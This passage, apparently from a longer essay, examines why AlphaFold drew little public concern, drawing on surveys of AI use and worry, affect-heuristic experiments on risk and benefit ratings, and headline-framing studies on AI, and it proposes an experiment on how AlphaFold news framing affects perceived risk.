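People did draw worrying conclusions from AI progress when it affected their own work. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their job also expected higher unemployment. AlphaFold threatened the expertise of a small number of structural biologists, and most people had no reason to expect the same to happen to them.

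### Using AI and worrying about it

Concern rose during ChatGPT's first months, which fits the idea that people start to worry about an AI system when they use it. Hardly anyone outside science used AlphaFold. Even if all 3.4 million users of its database had been American adults, they would have made up only about 1.3 per cent of a population of roughly 270 million, or about 44 people in a Pew sample of 3,488. The real number must be far smaller because the users are spread around the world.

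Chatbots reached a much larger public. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots, far more than in the summer of 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 65 per cent of adults in an Elon University poll in May had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025.

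Survey figures are evidence against the idea that using AI makes people worry about it. Concern stayed between 50 and 52 per cent from 2023 to 2026, while use grew. Blockchain News reported from the Anthropic survey that 54 per cent of daily users worried about job loss, one of the most feared effects of AI, compared with 70 per cent of non-users. Experience may have reassured the users, or worried people may avoid AI.

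In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited about it. Many of them had probably encountered AI in other forms, such as social media recommendations, but few had talked with a system like ChatGPT.

The explanation fits better if people worry about AI once it becomes part of ordinary life, whether or not they use it themselves. An office worker who never opens a chatbot can still see a colleague using one and wonder about her own job. People can also like using AI while worrying about its effects. Rainie and Anderson found that users generally spoke well of chatbots, for example as a way to learn new things, yet 69 per cent of adults thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. About half of users said they sometimes felt lazy when using one. Yam similarly told Wiblin that people are willing to use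 AI for daily chores but still worry about society.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also found that whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity depended strongly on how useful they thought it was and how engaged they were with it. Most people had no need to engage with AlphaFold and could see little that it changed. This distance from daily life could have kept public concern low even if every report had described AlphaFold in neutral terms.

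The surveys cannot prove this, because news coverage changed at the same time as use. The open letter calling for a pause and Hinton's warnings on leaving Google both came in the first half of 2023, so a person who became worried that spring might have been reacting to those warnings or to a chatbot at work. An experiment can separate the two causes by changing only what people read.

### Why a benefit can make a technology seem safer

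People tend to treat risk and benefit as opposites when researchers ask them to rate both. They rate vaccines and X-rays high on benefit and low on risk, and cigarettes the other way round. But a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. Across technologies, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because people rarely tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless.

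One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something by whether it feels good or bad. Most people who are asked how risky nuclear power is rely on their general feeling about it rather than on accident rates, and they use the same feeling to judge its benefits. If a text about cheap electricity improves that feeling, their estimate of the danger should fall, even though they have learned nothing new about the danger.

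*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested the idea with two experiments. In one, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and solar power. Half had about five seconds for each rating. If people rely on feelings when they have little time to think, this group should be more likely to rate high-benefit things as low in risk and low-benefit things as high in risk.

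The two ratings were more strongly opposed among the hurried students for 19 of the 23 items. The researchers measured this opposition by the correlation between the ratings, where −1 means they are perfect opposites and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. The average correlation across items was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. When the researchers calculated the correlations within each student's own answers, the difference was smaller and only on the edge of statistical significance.

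In the other experiment, which is closer to the question about AlphaFold, more than 200 University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated its risks and benefits again. Depending on the student's group, all three texts argued that the risk was high, that the risk was low, that the benefit was high or that the benefit was low. The instructions said that the technologies had both risks and benefits but that the texts would cover only one of the two.

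Students who read that nuclear power was safe lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not argued that it was beneficial. Across four kinds of text and three technologies, the rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in ten of 12 comparisons.

The averages make the effect look more dependable than it was for individuals. The text changed the rating it was meant to change in only 50 per cent of the 657 attempts. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent of the time and moved the opposite way 23 per cent of the time. The full chain that the theory describes therefore occurred in less than a quarter of all attempts:

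0.50 × 0.45 ≈ 0.23

Two decades later, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from Britain. It used the same three technologies and texts, with a better statistical method that accounted for each person giving several ratings. The unaddressed ratings changed as follows on the ten-point scale.

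| What the text argued | Rating it did not address | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Praising a technology's benefits made it seem less risky, by about six tenths of a point. The benefit-framing explanation depends on this effect, which held in a much larger sample than the original. An announcement that AlphaFold could lead to new medicines, with no mention of danger, is much like the text about high benefits.

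When Efendic and colleagues told people that a technology had few benefits, they expected ratings of its risk to rise, but the ratings fell very slightly. If the same is true of AlphaFold, reporters could have removed every exaggerated claim about cures without making readers more worried. Derek Lowe's doubts about its value for drug discovery, for example, made AlphaFold seem less useful but did not present it as dangerous.

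Information about risk had a larger effect than information about benefits, though the experimenters had not tried to make the texts equally persuasive. A few sentences about possible misuse might therefore have influenced readers more than the same amount of praise. If so, leaving risk out of the announcements mattered more than including benefits.

Neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that people might reach the same answers by reasoning. A reader could assume, for example, that regulators allow a technology into wide use only if they have found it reasonably safe. Similarly, a reader who saw respected scientists welcome AlphaFold might reasonably infer that they had no serious worries about it. That inference alone would lower the reader's estimate of the risk.

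The technologies also differ from AlphaFold in how familiar they were to readers. Almost everyone has an opinion about nuclear power, so a text can raise or lower an existing estimate of its risk. Few readers in 2020 had any idea how dangerous a protein predictor might be, so a message about AlphaFold's benefits may have had little fear to reduce. The more relevant effect would have been to prevent fear from forming, which neither experiment measured.

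### Messages about AI

People seem to treat risk and benefit as opposites for AI too. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a survey in which 1,100 people in Germany rated short scenarios about AI. The more benefit they saw, the less risk they tended to see, and benefits influenced how positive they felt overall more than risks did. This fits the affect heuristic, but the survey didn't experimentally vary the information people received, so some of the scenarios may have been both safer and more useful.

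The largest relevant experiments on AI are those of Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, all from the United States except for 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, and each group saw only one kind:

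- AI as a threat to humanity's survival
- harms that AI causes now
- AI's beneficial capabilities

A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and found no consistent evidence that it does. Even after reading about catastrophe, people rated AI as more capable of causing these harms than of causing a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

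These effects are about as large as the ones in the nuclear power experiment. A five-point scale covers four points from end to end and a ten-point scale covers nine, so both messages moved the average answer by about 7 per cent of the available range:

0.28 / 4 ≈ 0.07, and 0.62 / 9 ≈ 0.07

A short text can evidently change opinions about a technology a little, but it is unlikely to calm a frightened public by itself.

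Results from the group that read about AI's benefits would be the most relevant to AlphaFold, but the main article gives effect sizes only for the headlines about extinction. It therefore supports the general point that headlines can influence perceived risk, but does not show how much good news about AI reduces it. Even if it did, the result would be about AI as a whole, and someone might feel relaxed about protein prediction while remaining anxious about chatbots.

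In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used earlier evidence and a test with 1,063 respondents to conclude that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms, such as losing a job or damage to mental health and relationships. Warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public action. The researchers worked for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical interest in finding an effective message. Their conclusion is compatible with the results of Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make a catastrophe seem more possible without leading anyone to join a campaign.

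AlphaFold was hard to use in the kind of message that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. It did not replace office workers or keep teenagers awake at night. To use it as a warning, a campaigner would have had to talk about a hypothetical poisoner or the speed of AI research, and both are remote from most people's lives. The result supports the explanation based on daily life, since people can ignore a danger that seems remote even when someone describes it to them.

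### An experiment on AlphaFold itself

No published experiment seems to have varied whether people read about an AI system as a medical advance or as a sign of rapid progress in AI. It would not be hard to run. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups different but accurate accounts of the 2020 contest:

- one about possible medicines
- one about a company that beat nearly a hundred research groups and came years ahead of expert forecasts
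- one with both of these
- one with only the scores

Everyone would then rate the risks of AlphaFold and, separately, of AI in general. If readers of the medical account were less worried than readers of the bare scores, that would directly support the benefit-framing explanation. If the account of rapid progress produced no more worry than the scores, a different headline in 2020 would probably have changed little. Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people in each group to detect a modest effect, or 588 in all, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

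The researchers should also question the same people again a month later. Finucane and colleagues and Efendic and colleagues collected the new ratings immediately after participants read the texts, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so these experiments don't show whether the effects lasted until the next day. Repeated coverage over years might strengthen a small effect, or the effect of each article might fade before the next one appeared. Readers outside an experiment also choose their own news, and those who choose stories about protein research may already have been hopeful about science.

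An experiment run now could not recreate the audience that first read about AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, because those readers had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Participants would already have opinions about ChatGPT, and many would worry about jobs when they read anything with "AI" in the headline.
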